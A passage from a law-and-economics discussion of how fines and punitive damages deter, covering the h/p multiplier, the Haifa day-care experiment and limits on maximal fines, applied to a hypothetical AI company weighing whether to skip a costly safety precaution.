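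Ayal, in *Can We Compensate for Incompensable Harms?*, admired the idea but raised several objections. One is that people's spending on safety is a biased guide to what they care about. A 1 percent risk of losing $100,000 and a 50 percent risk of losing $2,000 have the same expected cost, yet people tend to treat the larger probability as more real. Because most people err in the same direction, averaging over many people doesn't remove the error. This is a serious problem for a catastrophe with odds of 1 in 1,000, because damages based on ordinary spending would probably be too low.

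Ayal also pointed out that "one equation cannot be used to calculate two unknowns". A court that uses Hand's formula to find the damages can't also use it to find the right precaution, so the standard has to come from somewhere else. For AI, this means the method works only when officials already know the right conduct, and then Cooter's 1984 rule favors forbidding departures from it anyway.

Ayal's last doubt is whether people can be compensated for a risk if they can't be compensated for the harm. A parent who refuses to put a price on a child's life may also refuse to put one on endangering it. Parents do accept small risks to their children, such as when they drive them to school, but they choose those risks and the family benefits. Most people whom an AI company endangers did not choose the risk, so the objection is stronger in their case.

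### Whether a penalty is only a price

Many economists would say that prices and penalties differ less than Cooter suggested. The textbook *The Economic Approach to Law* treats damages, fines and prison all as "implicit prices" for certain kinds of behavior.

Becker used this idea in 1968 to answer people who thought fines immoral because they put crimes on sale. He argued that if a fine is the price of an offense, so is a prison term. The price of stealing a car might be six months in jail, and the only difference is that the thief pays in time instead of money. This is a good reply to someone who objects to fines and accepts prison, but it doesn't show that forbidding an act is the same as permitting it for a charge.

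Shavell gives a reason to resist that further step. A customer who pays $3 for a loaf of bread shows that it is worth at least $3 to them, so the sale is a good thing if $3 covers the cost of making the loaf. An offender who risks a sanction shows only that the gain exceeds the *expected* sanction, which may be far below the harm. The invented company faces a 1 in 2,000 chance of losing $500 billion, an expected sanction of $250 million. It would accept that to save $2 billion, even while imposing $10 billion of expected harm on everyone else, so its willingness to risk the sanction is not evidence that it should go ahead.

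Shavell's argument depends on expected sanctions sometimes differing from the harm. Other writers think a penalty would differ from a price even if sanctions always equaled the harm. Migotti (2015), in *Paying a Price, Facing a Fine, Counting the Cost*, concedes that some penalties can easily be made to look just like prices, but denies that the two are equivalent in practice merely because both attach costs to actions. Cooter wrote in 1999 that punishment "subordinates the individual's freedom to the group's judgment about right and wrong". On this view, someone who pays a price has done everything the law requires, whereas someone who pays a penalty has still breached a duty and can't earn the right to do so again by paying again.

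An economist can accept much of this and treat it as a question of fact. If people obey a rule partly because it is a rule, smaller penalties are enough to make them comply. *Three Effects of Social Norms on Law* (Cooter, 2000) gives the example of a smoking ban that people obey although nobody enforces it. It is less clear whether companies behave this way, but they employ people who do, and an engineer might refuse to carry out an illegal plan but go along with one that is only expensive.

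### The day-care experiment

If a prohibition has authority of its own, a small fine might weaken it by making the conduct look like something for sale. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) provides the best-known evidence, from a 1998 study of parents arriving late to collect their children from ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel.

The centers closed at four in the afternoon, and their contracts with parents did not mention lateness. For four weeks the researchers counted late arrivals. They then introduced a fine at six randomly chosen centers and left the other four as controls. Parents who came ten or more minutes late had to pay 10 shekels per child, about $2.70 at the time. A babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, and the fine for illegal parking was 75 shekels. After twelve weeks the centers dropped the fine, and the researchers kept counting for another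 four weeks.

| Average late arrivals per center per week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centers with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centers without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled at the centers with the fine and stayed high after the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offered two main explanations and said they could not decide between them from their data.

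One explanation is that the fine gave parents information. Before it was introduced, they didn't know what would happen if they were late too often, and might have feared that the center would expel their child. The small fine suggested that nothing worse was coming, and ending it didn't bring back the fear.

The other explanation is that the fine changed how parents saw lateness. They had seen a teacher who stayed late as doing them a favor, which they shouldn't abuse. Once there was a charge, they could buy the extra time without guilt, and they kept seeing it as a service even after the charge was removed.

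Neither explanation implies that fines fail in general. Gneezy and Rustichini accepted that a large enough fine would reduce lateness, and noted that many American day-care centers charge large late fees that rise with the delay.

Some economists doubted the data. The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein, quoted by Econlib, looked into the study and complained that nobody had checked the research assistants' records for accuracy. He was also not allowed to speak to the teachers. Gneezy and Rustichini repeated the experiment in *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005) with some changes Rubinstein had suggested, including permission to call the managers. Lateness rose again at the six centers with a fine, most of all among families who had often been late before. This makes a recording error less likely, although the same two researchers ran both studies.

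Attempts by others to reproduce the Haifa result have had mixed results. When people in online surveys imagined themselves as the parents, a fine made them less inclined to be late, and this effect disappeared once the fine was removed. Answers about an imaginary case are weaker evidence than real parents' behavior, but they are a reason not to assume the Haifa result is typical.

Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019), in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, paid people to accept a contract to do a task. Anyone who broke the contract kept the money and left a partner with extra work. Average performance was the same whether breaking it cost nothing, a small payment to the partner or a payment proportional to the extra work. But selfish participants complied more when they had to pay, while those who cared about others complied less. When the payment went to the experimenter instead of the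 partner, participants who cared about others complied more.

That last result matters for public penalties because the Haifa parents paid the owner of the center they were inconveniencing, which looks like buying a service. A company that pays a fine to the treasury buys nothing from the people it endangered, so it may be less likely to see the fine as a price. The form of the payment may matter too. In *Fee vs Fine*, an experiment in which participants could take money, a fee paid beforehand reduced the amount taken, while an equal fine paid afterward had no significant overall effect, so calling a payment a fee evidently doesn't always encourage the conduct.

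The information explanation is probably the more worrying one for a frontier AI company, because it doesn't depend on anyone feeling guilty. Suppose the law on skipping a safety precaution is vague, and the board fears that regulators might shut the company down. If the legislature then makes a $10 million fine the only penalty, the board learns that it can save $2 billion by skipping the precaution and lose at most 0.5% of that to the fine.

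## Setting the fine: harm divided by the probability of being held liable

A $10 million fine would not persuade the hypothetical company to spend $2 billion on a precaution. The standard method for setting a better figure starts from the harm that the precaution prevents, but officials can also start from the money that the company saves by skipping it.

An offender goes ahead if the gain is greater than the expected fine, pf. If the act does harm h, society is better off if it happens only when the gain is greater than h. These two tests give the same answer if pf = h, so the fine should be

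f = h / p.

Economists call 1/p the *multiplier*, because it is the number by which the harm has to be multiplied.

For example, a haulage firm can save money by tipping a load of waste into a river, which does $3,000 of damage. If the authorities catch one load in five, the multiplier is five and the fine is $15,000. The expected fine is $3,000, so the firm will use a proper dump whenever that costs less than $3,000. If the fine were $3,000, the firm would expect to pay $600 and would tip the waste even if a proper dump cost $700. If the fine were $30,000, the firm would spend up to $6,000 to prevent $3,000 of damage.

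If each prosecution costs the state $500, the firm should pay that as well, which raises the fine to $15,500. The $500 is not multiplied because the state spends it only on the firms it catches. Shavell explains that the best fine tends to be lower than h/p if offenders are risk averse.

### From Bentham to punitive damages

The idea that punishment should make up for the offenders who escape is much older than the formula. Bentham (1789), in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, wrote that a punishment must outweigh the profit of the offense, and that it must grow "in proportion as it falls short in point of certainty". He added that for habitual offenses that make money and are rarely detected, such as counterfeiting, the punishment should also outweigh the profit from the offender's earlier undetected offenses. If a counterfeiter makes $100 each time and the authorities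 detect one offense in ten, the punishment has to be worse than losing $1,000.

Bentham presented the rule about habits as an addition to the rule about certainty, but a legislator who applied both to this counterfeiter would count the nine undetected offenses twice and arrive at $10,000. Both rules also start from the offender's profit. Bentham said that greater harm justifies more punishment, but he did not set the punishment equal to the harm.

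Becker tied the fine to the harm in his formula for the case in which the state convicts every offender. Dividing the harm by p, the probability of being held liable, extends the formula to cases in which some offenders escape. Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, credits Becker's article with much of the prominence of the multiplier 1/p in modern economics.

In *Punitive Damages*, Polinsky and Shavell (1998) applied the same reasoning to a controversial part of American law, the money that a court awards a plaintiff beyond compensation for the harm suffered. They argued that, for deterrence, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. If the river's owners sue the haulage firm, they should receive $3,000 in compensation and $12,000 in punitive damages, which add up to h/p.

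Under this rule, if an oil tanker runs aground in full view of a town, its owner should pay no punitive damages, even if the captain was drunk, because it had little chance of escaping liability. But a company that made an innocent mistake should pay them if it would probably have escaped liability. Calandrillo (2012) accepts this second point and says that courts are wrong to require reprehensible or intentional conduct first. Polinsky and Shavell recognized that their proposal conflicts with what courts actually do, which is to give a lot of weight to how badly the defendant behaved and how rich it is. The conflict is smaller when the bad behavior is a cover-up, since hiding the evidence also lowers p.

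They allowed one exception when the goal is deterrence. Someone who hurts another person out of malice may gain from it in a way society doesn't want to count, and a court may need punitive damages to take that gain away. They also considered punishment as a goal in its own right, and doubted that punitive damages achieve it against corporations, because the company's shareholders and customers often bear the cost while the employees who were to blame may lose nothing.

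### What belongs in the probability

Before an offender pays anything, somebody has to notice the harm and trace it to its source, a victim or prosecutor has to bring a case, and a court has to find it proved. To calculate p, the probability of being held liable, officials multiply the probabilities that a case gets through each stage, given that it got through the one before.

The probability of liability can be low even if no single stage looks very difficult. Suppose that everyone would notice a catastrophe caused by the invented company, investigators would trace it to the company 80 percent of the time, the government would then sue 90 percent of the time, and it would win 70 percent of those cases. The probability of liability is then 1 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 0.5.

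Each stage can have several parts. In Shavell's example of a restaurant with an unsafe kitchen, an official estimating its chance of being penalized has to consider how often inspectors visit, whether the staff would report the problem and whether customers would notice anything wrong.

Several features of AI could lower these chances. People may not notice some harms, such as slightly worse lending decisions by banks that all rely on the same flawed model. Other harms will be obvious but hard to trace. *The Unidentified Wrongdoer* groups unbranded defective products with hit-and-run accidents because in both cases the victim may be unable to find anyone to sue. A model that somebody has copied, modified and re-released without a name is much like an unbranded product.

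Tracing can fail even when the type of product is known. The plaintiff in *Collins v. Eli Lilly Co* (1984) alleged that DES, a drug her mother took while pregnant, had injured her. She could not identify the company that made it, because some DES was generic, many companies sold it, records were missing and years had passed. Some courts adapted their rules so that such plaintiffs could win, and others rejected their claims, so p depends partly on the law. A victim of AI misuse could have the same difficulty if the criminals used several companies' models and nobody kept the logs.

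Proving liability may be even harder. The government might have to show that the skipped precaution would have prevented the catastrophe, and many of the experts who could testify about this would work for the company. A government might also be reluctant to sue a company that its army depends on. An extreme catastrophe could even destroy the evidence or the courts.

There are also reasons to think p would be fairly high for a large catastrophe. Investigators would put far more effort into it than into a minor accident, and only a handful of companies train frontier models. No such catastrophe has happened, so there is no data on p, and the invented company's 0.5 could be much too high or too low.

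### The $20 trillion fine

The 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe is not part of p. If the state fines the company only after a catastrophe, p is the chance that the company has to pay once the catastrophe has happened. The fine based on harm is therefore

$10 trillion / 0.5 = $20 trillion.

It is tempting to divide instead by 1 in 2,000, the chance that the catastrophe happens and the company has to pay for it. That would give a fine of $20 quadrillion, which is a thousand times too large. The low chance of a catastrophe makes the expected fine smaller, but it makes the expected harm smaller by the same proportion. If q is the chance of the catastrophe, the expected fine equals the expected harm when

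qpf = qh,

and q cancels. With a fine of $20 trillion, the company expects to pay 0.001 × 0.5 × $20 trillion, or $10 billion, which is the expected harm. With a fine of $20 quadrillion, it would expect to pay $10 trillion.

An act-based fine for skipping the precaution is the expected harm of $10 billion, which already includes the 1 in 1,000 chance that the harm occurs, divided by p, the chance that inspectors discover the omission. If p is also 0.5, the fine is $20 billion.

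### A fine that only outweighs the gain

Officials who have decided to forbid an act may want only to make it unprofitable, as Bentham did. For this they need to compare the fine with the gain, and here the chance of the catastrophe does matter, because the company keeps its saving whether or not the catastrophe happens. If g is the gain, the fine has to satisfy qpf > g, so it must be just over

g / (qp) = $2 billion / (0.001 × 0.5) = $4 trillion.

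The fine based on harm is five times as large because the expected harm is five times the saving. If officials have all their numbers right, the extra $16 trillion doesn't change the company's decision, but it provides a margin for error if they don't. Shavell imagines an act that gains the offender $1,000 and does $1 million of harm. If a court tries to take away the gain but estimates it at $950, the offender keeps $50 and will do it again. If the court instead based the fine on the harm, it could underestimate the harm by a very large amount and still deter the act.

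The same is true of the invented company. If officials think the precaution costs $1.9 billion, they will set a gain-based fine just above $3.8 trillion, and the company will skip the precaution. If they use the harm-based formula and underestimate the harm by three quarters, the fine will be $5 trillion, which is still enough.

The gain-based fine also requires officials to know q, which is probably the most disputed number in the example. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, the fine has to rise to $40 trillion to outweigh the same saving. The harm-based fine stays at $20 trillion, so the company will skip the precaution. That is the right decision at those odds, because the precaution would cost $2 billion and prevent only $1 billion of expected harm.

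A gain-based fine cannot make this distinction, because it is designed to stop the act however much the offender gains. If the precaution cost $15 billion, a gain-based fine of just over $30 trillion would force the company to buy it, even though it prevents only $10 billion of expected harm. Such a fine makes sense only if officials have already compared the precaution's cost with its benefit. Cooter thought a court awarding punitive damages should typically impose the smallest punishment that deters the wrongdoing, which is reasonable if the court is confident the conduct was wrong.

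### When care changes the odds

So far p has not depended on how carefully the offender behaves, but Craswell argued that it usually does. Police are more likely to stop a driver who is 30 miles an hour over the limit than one who is 5 over, and people with large losses are more likely to sue than people with small ones. Under fault-based liability, a careful defendant also has a better chance of winning in court. The lower chance of having to pay is already an incentive to take care, and a multiplier can make that incentive too strong.

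In Craswell's example, a firm has a 1 percent chance of leaking toxic waste and doing $6 million of damage. A precaution would limit the damage to $5 million. The precaution is therefore worth $10,000, which is 1 percent of the $1 million it would save.

If every firm that has a leak faces a 25 percent chance of liability, the simple formula of dividing harm by that probability works. A precaution that reduces expected harm by $10,000 would reduce the firm's expected payment by only $2,500 without a multiplier. A multiplier of four raises that reduction to the full $10,000.

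But suppose a firm has a 25 percent chance of being held liable without the precaution and a 10 percent chance with it. If a third of firms take the precaution, the average chance is 20 percent, and a legislature that relied on that average would choose a multiplier of five. The table compares this multiplier with two alternatives.

| Multiplier | Expected payment without the precaution | Expected payment with it | Saving from the precaution |
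|---|---|---|---|
| None | $15,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Five for every firm | $75,000 | $25,000 | $50,000 |
| Four without the precaution, ten with it | $60,000 | $50,000 | $10,000 |

A multiplier of five would lead firms to spend up to $50,000 on a precaution worth $10,000. Firms would make the right choice if there were no multiplier, or if the court based each firm's multiplier on its own chance of liability. Under separate multipliers, however, a careful firm would pay $50 million for a leak and a careless one only $24 million, which would be hard to explain to a jury.

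It is a coincidence that having no multiplier works perfectly here. Let H₀ and H₁ be the expected harm without and with the precaution, and p₀ and p₁ the corresponding chances of liability. A single multiplier for all firms gives the right incentive if it equals

(H₀ − H₁) / (p₀H₀ − p₁H₁).

In the example, the best multiplier is $10,000 / ($15,000 − $5,000), or 1. If the precaution reduced the chance of liability only to 20 percent, the best multiplier would be 2. If it reduced the chance to 5 percent, the best multiplier would be 0.8, so firms should pay less than the harm they cause.

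A flat fine, which is the same for every firm regardless of the damage, needs a different calculation. If taking care lowers a firm's chance of being held liable from 25 to 20 percent, the best flat fine is $20 million. Dividing each firm's harm by its own probability of liability would instead give fines of $24 million for a careless firm and $25 million for a careful one.

However, Craswell's alternatives can keep a firm in business when its work is worth less than the harm it causes. With no multiplier, the careful firm takes the right precautions but expects to pay only $5,000 for $50,000 of expected harm, so it might stay in business even if its work is worth only $20,000. A separate multiplier for each firm avoids this. Craswell acknowledged that it is also the easiest to calculate, because the court needs to know only the actual harm and chance of liability. To find the best single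 multiplier, a legislature also has to know how the harm and the chance of liability would change if firms took more care.

The argument matters most when careful companies still sometimes have to pay and the law uses one multiplier for everyone, as American antitrust law does when it triples damages. The argument makes no difference when careful companies never pay. The invented company would never pay if it took its precaution, because the precaution eliminates the risk, so the $20 trillion figure doesn't change.

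A less effective precaution would change the answer. Suppose it only halved the chance of a catastrophe, and a company that had taken it faced a 25 percent chance of liability instead of 50 percent. The precaution would then be worth $5 billion. By the formula above, the best multiplier would be about 1.33, and the fine would be about $13.3 trillion. A multiplier of 2 would make the company willing to spend $7.5 billion on the precaution, if it could pay the fine. Since it can't pay more than $500 billion, a multiplier of 2 wouldn't make it too careful in this case. Craswell's point is more useful for smaller AI harms, where companies can afford the fines.

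The multiplier can also change p directly. *Should Tort Damages Be Multiplied?* (Hylton and Miceli, 2002) considers a case in which only one victim in ten sues, because suing is expensive. If the law multiplies damages by ten, all the victims may sue, and the injurer will then pay ten times the harm. Using data on American lawsuits, Hylton and Miceli roughly estimated that a multiplier of about two would give the right deterrence for injuries in general. That figure reflects the cost of suing and assumes that victims know who hurt them, so it is of little use for AI harms that are hard to trace. It is also less relevant to a public fine, which doesn't depend on how many victims sue.

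### How the calculation goes wrong

A given error in estimating p, the probability of being held liable, changes the fine most when p is small. If an act does $1 million of harm, lowering p from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the fine from $2 million to $2.5 million, but lowering it from 0.02 to 0.01 raises the fine from $50 million to $100 million. A fine may be unreliable if an equally reasonable estimate of p would double or halve it.

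Craswell, following Polinsky and Shavell, noted that mistakes by juries may not matter if the average fine is right. But the average fine can be wrong even when juries' guesses of p are right on average. Suppose the true p is 0.2, and half of juries guess 0.1 while the other half guess 0.3. The fines are then ten times the harm and 3.3 times the harm, which average about 6.7 times the harm instead of the correct five.

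A company's response to a fine also depends on its own estimate of the chance of being held liable. If the true chance is 50 percent, the fine should be twice the harm. But if the company's managers think the chance is 10 percent, the fine they expect on average is only a fifth of the harm. Officials can look for such an underestimate by asking what the company's lawyers told the board.

Another mistake is to charge for harm that a different court or agency has already charged for. Suppose an accident does $1 million of harm and the company has a 50 percent chance of being held liable. If it is held liable, it should pay $2 million in total. If a court orders it to pay the victims $1 million and a regulator then fines it $2 million, it pays $3 million. The regulator should have deducted the compensation and fined it $1 million. This mistake can be detected by checking whether all the payments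 for one accident add up to more than h/p.

A company can also pay twice for harm it caused in the past. A multiplier charges an offender that the state catches for other occasions on which it would have escaped. If victims of those earlier occasions later sue, the company pays again unless the court credits the first payment.

The hardest offenses to set fines for are those concealed so well that officials have no evidence about p. Officials may not realize this, because their records contain only the offenses that somebody discovered. If a regulator knows of ten concealed safety failures and penalized the company for nine of them, p appears to be 0.9. But if another 90 were never discovered, p was really 0.09, and the fine should have been ten times as large. Signs of this problem include a suspiciously high rate of penalties among known cases, and known cases that all came to light by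 luck, such as through a single whistleblower.

A random audit might let the regulator estimate p, the probability of being held liable, which no formula can supply. If auditors closely examined a random sample of training runs and found ten failures, two of which the regulator had already penalized, then p would be about 0.2. The sample would be small, but the regulator would have some evidence for its multiplier.

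## Choosing how often to catch offenders, and why fines are rarely set as high as they could be

A regulator can learn the probability of liability from an audit, but the state also partly chooses that probability, because hiring more inspectors and prosecutors catches more offenders. Becker was the first economist to treat this probability as a choice. His argument implies, awkwardly, that the state should set every fine at everything the offender owns and then catch hardly anyone. Real legal systems do not do this, and some of their reasons apply much less to a large AI company than to a speeding driver.

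### The case for rare, ruinous fines

Shavell imagines people with $10,000 each who face a 10 percent chance of a $1,000 fine. If the state doubles the fine to $2,000 and halves the probability to 5 percent, the expected fine is still $100, but the state needs fewer inspectors. If each percentage point of probability costs $1 million a year, the state saves $5 million a year.

| Fine | Probability of liability | Expected fine | Yearly cost of enforcement |
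|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10% | $100 | $10 million |
| $2,000 | 5% | $100 | $5 million |
| $10,000 | 1% | $100 | $1 million |

A risk-neutral offender finds all three policies equally unpleasant, so the state should choose the cheapest. The state can't go beyond the last row, because a fine of $10,000 already takes everything the offender has.

The general proof is short. As before, g is the gain from the act, f the fine, p the probability of liability, y the offender's wealth and c(p) the cost of catching offenders. Here h is the harm, and z(g) describes how common each size of gain is. Social welfare is

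W = ∫ (g − h) z(g) dg − c(p),

where the integral covers every gain above pf. Now suppose that the best fine were less than y. The state could raise it to y and lower the probability from p to pf/y. The expected fine would still be pf, so the same people would offend and the integral would not change. But enforcement would cost less, so welfare would rise, and the original fine was not the best one after all.

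The proof holds for any size of harm, h, so it applies to littering as much as to arson, which is the first sign that it leaves something out. It also requires one authority to control both the fine and the probability of catching offenders. A judge who sets a fine usually has no say over the inspection budget, and for that judge the best fine is still the harm divided by the probability.

### Why some under-deterrence is worth accepting

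If the harm in Shavell's example is $100, a 1 percent chance of a $10,000 fine makes the expected fine equal to the harm. Polinsky and Shavell showed in 1984 that the state should set the expected fine a little below the harm.

Suppose the enforcer cuts the probability of catching an offender from 1 percent to 0.99 percent, which lowers the expected fine from $100 to $99. The only additional offenders are people who gain between $99 and $100 from the act. Each does $100 of harm, so society loses less than $1 on each, while enforcement spending falls by 1 percent.

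How far should this go? Suppose 100,000 people could commit the act, and their gains range evenly from zero to $200. If the state lowers the probability to 0.8 percent, the expected fine is $80 and 10,000 more people offend. Society loses an average of $10 on each of them, or $100,000 in total, but it saves $200,000 on enforcement. In this example 0.8 percent is the best the state can do. The general condition is

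y(h − py) z(py) = c′(p).

The left side is the benefit of slightly raising the probability, which deters people whose gain is about py and who would have done h of harm. The right side is the cost of raising it. Since that cost is positive, the harm h must be greater than the expected fine py.

If each percentage point cost $5 million instead of $1 million, the best probability in this example would be zero. Shavell accepts this and says some harms are small enough for the state to leave alone.

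The result assumes that the additional offenders do almost no net harm, which is reasonable for a large population with many different gains but less so for a single company. The invented company saves $2 billion by skipping a precaution that prevents $10 billion of expected harm. Lowering its expected fine from $10 billion to $3 billion would not change its behavior, but lowering it to $1.9 billion would lead it to skip the precaution, causing an expected net loss to society of $8 billion. A regulator who isn't sure what the precaution costs should therefore keep the expected fine well above its estimate of that cost.

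### How far practice is from the theory

States catch few offenders. Polinsky and Shavell cite American figures from the 1990s in which the chance of arrest was about 14 percent for burglary and 0.3 percent for drunk driving. But fines are far too low to make up for this. In 1995 the US tax authorities audited 1.7 percent of individual returns, and the usual penalty for underpayment was 20 percent of the missing tax, so someone who hid a dollar of tax could expect to pay about two cents. The expected fine for driving drunk was $12.82 in 1986 dollars, while the expected harm was $47.77.

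Companies were not punished much more heavily. Mark Cohen, whose work Polinsky and Shavell cite, found that the monetary sanctions federal courts imposed on corporations in the mid-1980s averaged 33 percent of the harm. That figure excludes restitution, civil penalties and private lawsuits, so companies paid more in total.

Polinsky and Shavell conclude that in many areas the state could double its fines, spend less on enforcement and lose no deterrence. Most of the objections to taking everything an offender owns hardly apply to this more modest proposal.

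### What goes wrong when fines are very high

**Risk aversion.** *The Optimal Tradeoff Between the Probability and Magnitude of Fines* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1979) made the earliest formal objection to setting fines as high as possible. When offenders are risk averse, a rare, large fine brings in less money than a frequent, small one that deters them equally, and the lost revenue may outweigh the savings on enforcement. Shavell suggests that the best fine for people with $10,000 might be about $300.

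Polinsky and Shavell also show that when offenders are risk averse and not too poor, the best fine is always below the maximum if catching them is cheap enough. If catching them cost nothing, the state would catch everyone and charge them exactly the harm, so offenders would face no uncertainty about the fine. Under fault-based liability without mistakes, this reason for keeping fines below the maximum disappears, because everyone complies and nobody is fined.

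**One probability for everybody.** The proof assumes that all offenders have the same wealth. *A Note on Optimal Fines When Wealth Varies Among Individuals* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1991) finds that when they don't, the best fine is generally less than the richest people own, and may be less than most people own.

The same patrol catches rich and poor drivers, so both face the same chance of being caught. Suppose half of drivers own $1,000, the other half own $100,000, and speeding does $100 of harm. To have much effect on the poorer drivers, the state needs to catch speeders perhaps 8 percent of the time. At that rate, a fine of $1,250 makes the richer drivers expect to pay $100, which equals the harm. If the state took their whole $100,000, they would expect to pay $8,000 each time they sped, and some might give up driving for fear of misreading a speed limit sign.

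A similar problem arises when one inspector looks for many kinds of offense, which Polinsky and Shavell call *general enforcement*. Suppose an auditor checking an AI company's records has a 20 percent chance of finding any given violation. The fine should then be $5 million for a late report that does $1 million of harm, and $50 billion for an omission with $10 billion of expected harm. Only a violation that does $100 billion of harm or more should draw the full $500 billion the company can pay. The state could save money by auditing less and raising the smaller fines to compensate, but it could not raise the largest one, so it would deter the worst violations less. This is probably the best explanation of why governments rarely impose ruinous fines for minor offenses such as illegal parking.

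Offenders can also lower their chance of being caught and punished by buying radar detectors, shredding documents or hiring better lawyers. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, showed that the best fine is not necessarily the highest possible one, because higher fines encourage this spending, which is a cost to society.

A larger fine gives offenders more reason to hide. Suppose a factory can cut its chance of being caught from 10 percent to 5 percent. It will pay up to $1 million to do so if the fine is $20 million, and up to $10 million if the fine is $200 million. Raising the fine tenfold therefore raises the deterrent less than tenfold, and the factory spends money on concealment that could have gone toward preventing the harm. *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections* extends Malik's work and finds that the best fine is still the maximum when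 inspectors arrive without warning, but may be lower when they announce their visits, presumably because the warning gives the factory time to tidy up.

Judges and juries may refuse to convict when they think a penalty is far too harsh. In eighteenth-century England, stealing goods worth 40 shillings from a house was a capital crime, and juries often valued the goods at 39 shillings to save the thief's life. William Blackstone, the leading legal writer of the time, called this "pious perjury".

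Honest jurors can have the same effect. Wrongly ruining somebody is worse than wrongly fining them $500, so jurors may reasonably want stronger evidence before they convict. Suppose juries convict 80 percent of guilty defendants when the fine is $1 million, but only 6 percent when it is $10 million. A guilty defendant's expected fine at trial falls from $800,000 to $600,000, so the higher fine deters less. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* reaches a similar conclusion from a different model, in which officials can't set the fine and the probability independently and harsher punishment may reduce deterrence.

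**Mistaken convictions.** Deterrence depends on the difference between what guilty and innocent people expect to pay. If courts acquit 20 percent of the guilty people they try and convict 10 percent of the innocent ones, that difference is only 70 percent of the fine. This is a reason to avoid maximum fines when people are risk averse rather than risk neutral, because a ruinous fine then also frightens the innocent, who usually far outnumber the guilty.

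If all crimes carry the same penalty, an offender has no reason to choose a smaller one. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, observed that a thief who will lose a hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000. Economists call the incentive to choose the smaller crime *marginal deterrence*. The state can partly restore this incentive by working harder to catch the worst offenders, but it can't do this when one inspection uncovers every kind of offense.

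### Fairness and constitutional limits

Most people would object to a $10,000 fine for littering even if none of these problems arose. They think a punishment should fit what the offender did, regardless of how many other litterers get away. Shavell suggests that people might consider $10 or $20 fair, while the formula could give a fine of $200 because the authorities catch so few litterers.

Polinsky and Shavell bring this view into their model by assuming that people care about the fairness of sanctions as they care about other things. People consider a particular sanction fair for each act, depending on how bad the act is but not on the probability of liability. Moving away from that sanction lowers welfare. The best sanction is then a compromise between the fair one and the one that deters at the lowest cost.

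If people won't accept a high fine for an offense, the state has to catch more offenders to deter it equally well. Suppose people won't accept a fine above $100 for double parking, and the state wants an expected fine of $10. It has to catch one offender in ten. If it could fine each of them $10,000, it would need to catch only one in a thousand.

A limit on fines can also make enforcement not worth its cost. In the earlier example with 100,000 potential offenders, the best probability of catching an offender was 0.8 percent when the fine was $10,000. If fairness limits the fine to $5,000, the best probability rises to 1.2 percent. If the limit is $2,000, raising the expected fine costs so much that the state should not enforce the law at all. Anyone who argues for lenient fines on grounds of fairness should therefore check that the government will pay for the extra inspectors.

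Another complaint is that it's unfair to punish one offender when a hundred others escaped by luck. This also favors smaller fines and more frequent detection.

Because this model treats fairness as a preference, it would justify harsher sanctions if the public were vindictive. A philosopher who thinks disproportionate punishment is wrong would say it is still wrong if the public enjoys it. The model is more useful for predicting which penalties a democracy will tolerate than for deciding which are just.

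Courts also enforce a version of proportionality. The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids "excessive fines". In the leading case, *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), a traveler tried to leave the country with $357,144 in unreported cash, and the government wanted to keep all of it. The Supreme Court held that this would be grossly disproportional to the gravity of the offense, which had deprived the government only of information. The majority did not try to estimate how many other travelers carry cash out undetected, which an economist would have done first. In 2019 the Court held that the ban also applies to the states, and Colorado's supreme court held that it protects corporations.

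The Supreme Court separately limited punitive damages in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), saying that few awards would be constitutional if the punitive part were ten or more times the compensation. Punitive damages of nine times the harm, plus compensation, total ten times the harm, which is enough to make up for a probability of liability as low as 10 percent. The invented company has a 50 percent chance of liability for a catastrophe, so under the formula its punitive damages need only equal the compensation, and its limited wealth is a far tighter constraint than the Court's rule.

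### Does certainty deter more than severity?

Becker reported a common belief among people with judicial experience that making punishment more likely reduces crime more than making it harsher. If they are right, high fines with few convictions would deter less crime than one would expect from multiplying the fine by the probability of conviction.

Shavell points out that the comparison makes sense only for equal percentage changes. If there is a 20 percent chance of a $500 fine, doubling either the chance or the fine doubles the expected fine. A risk-neutral person should respond equally to either change, and a risk-averse person should respond more to the larger fine. The judges' belief therefore seems to contradict the standard theory. Shavell suggests that many offenders can't pay a larger fine, so threatening them with one achieves nothing. Another possibility is that offenders don't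 notice the increase. If robbery can bring anything from a month to ten years in prison, few robbers will know that the average sentence has risen by six months.

The evidence on street crime mostly favors the judges. Chalfin and McCrary (2017), in *Criminal Deterrence*, reviewed two decades of economic research and found considerable evidence that crime responds to policing but far less that it responds to the severity of sentences. Nagin (2013), in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, reached a similar conclusion, but noted that the evidence for the effect of certainty is almost entirely about the chance of being caught rather than the chance of conviction after an arrest.

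Cities with more crime hire more police, which makes it hard to measure how much police reduce crime. One solution is to study a change in policing that had nothing to do with crime rates. After terrorists bombed the main Jewish center in Buenos Aires in 1994, the government posted police outside Jewish institutions throughout the city. *Do Police Reduce Crime?* (Di Tella and Schargrodsky, 2004) found that car thefts fell by about 75 percent on the guarded blocks but did not fall one or two blocks away. *Are U.S. Cities Underpoliced?* (Chalfin and McCrary, 2018), a broader study, used decades of data from American cities and corrected for errors in the counts of officers. Its estimates imply that 10 percent more police means about 6.7 percent fewer murders, 3.4 percent fewer violent crimes and 1.7 percent fewer property crimes.

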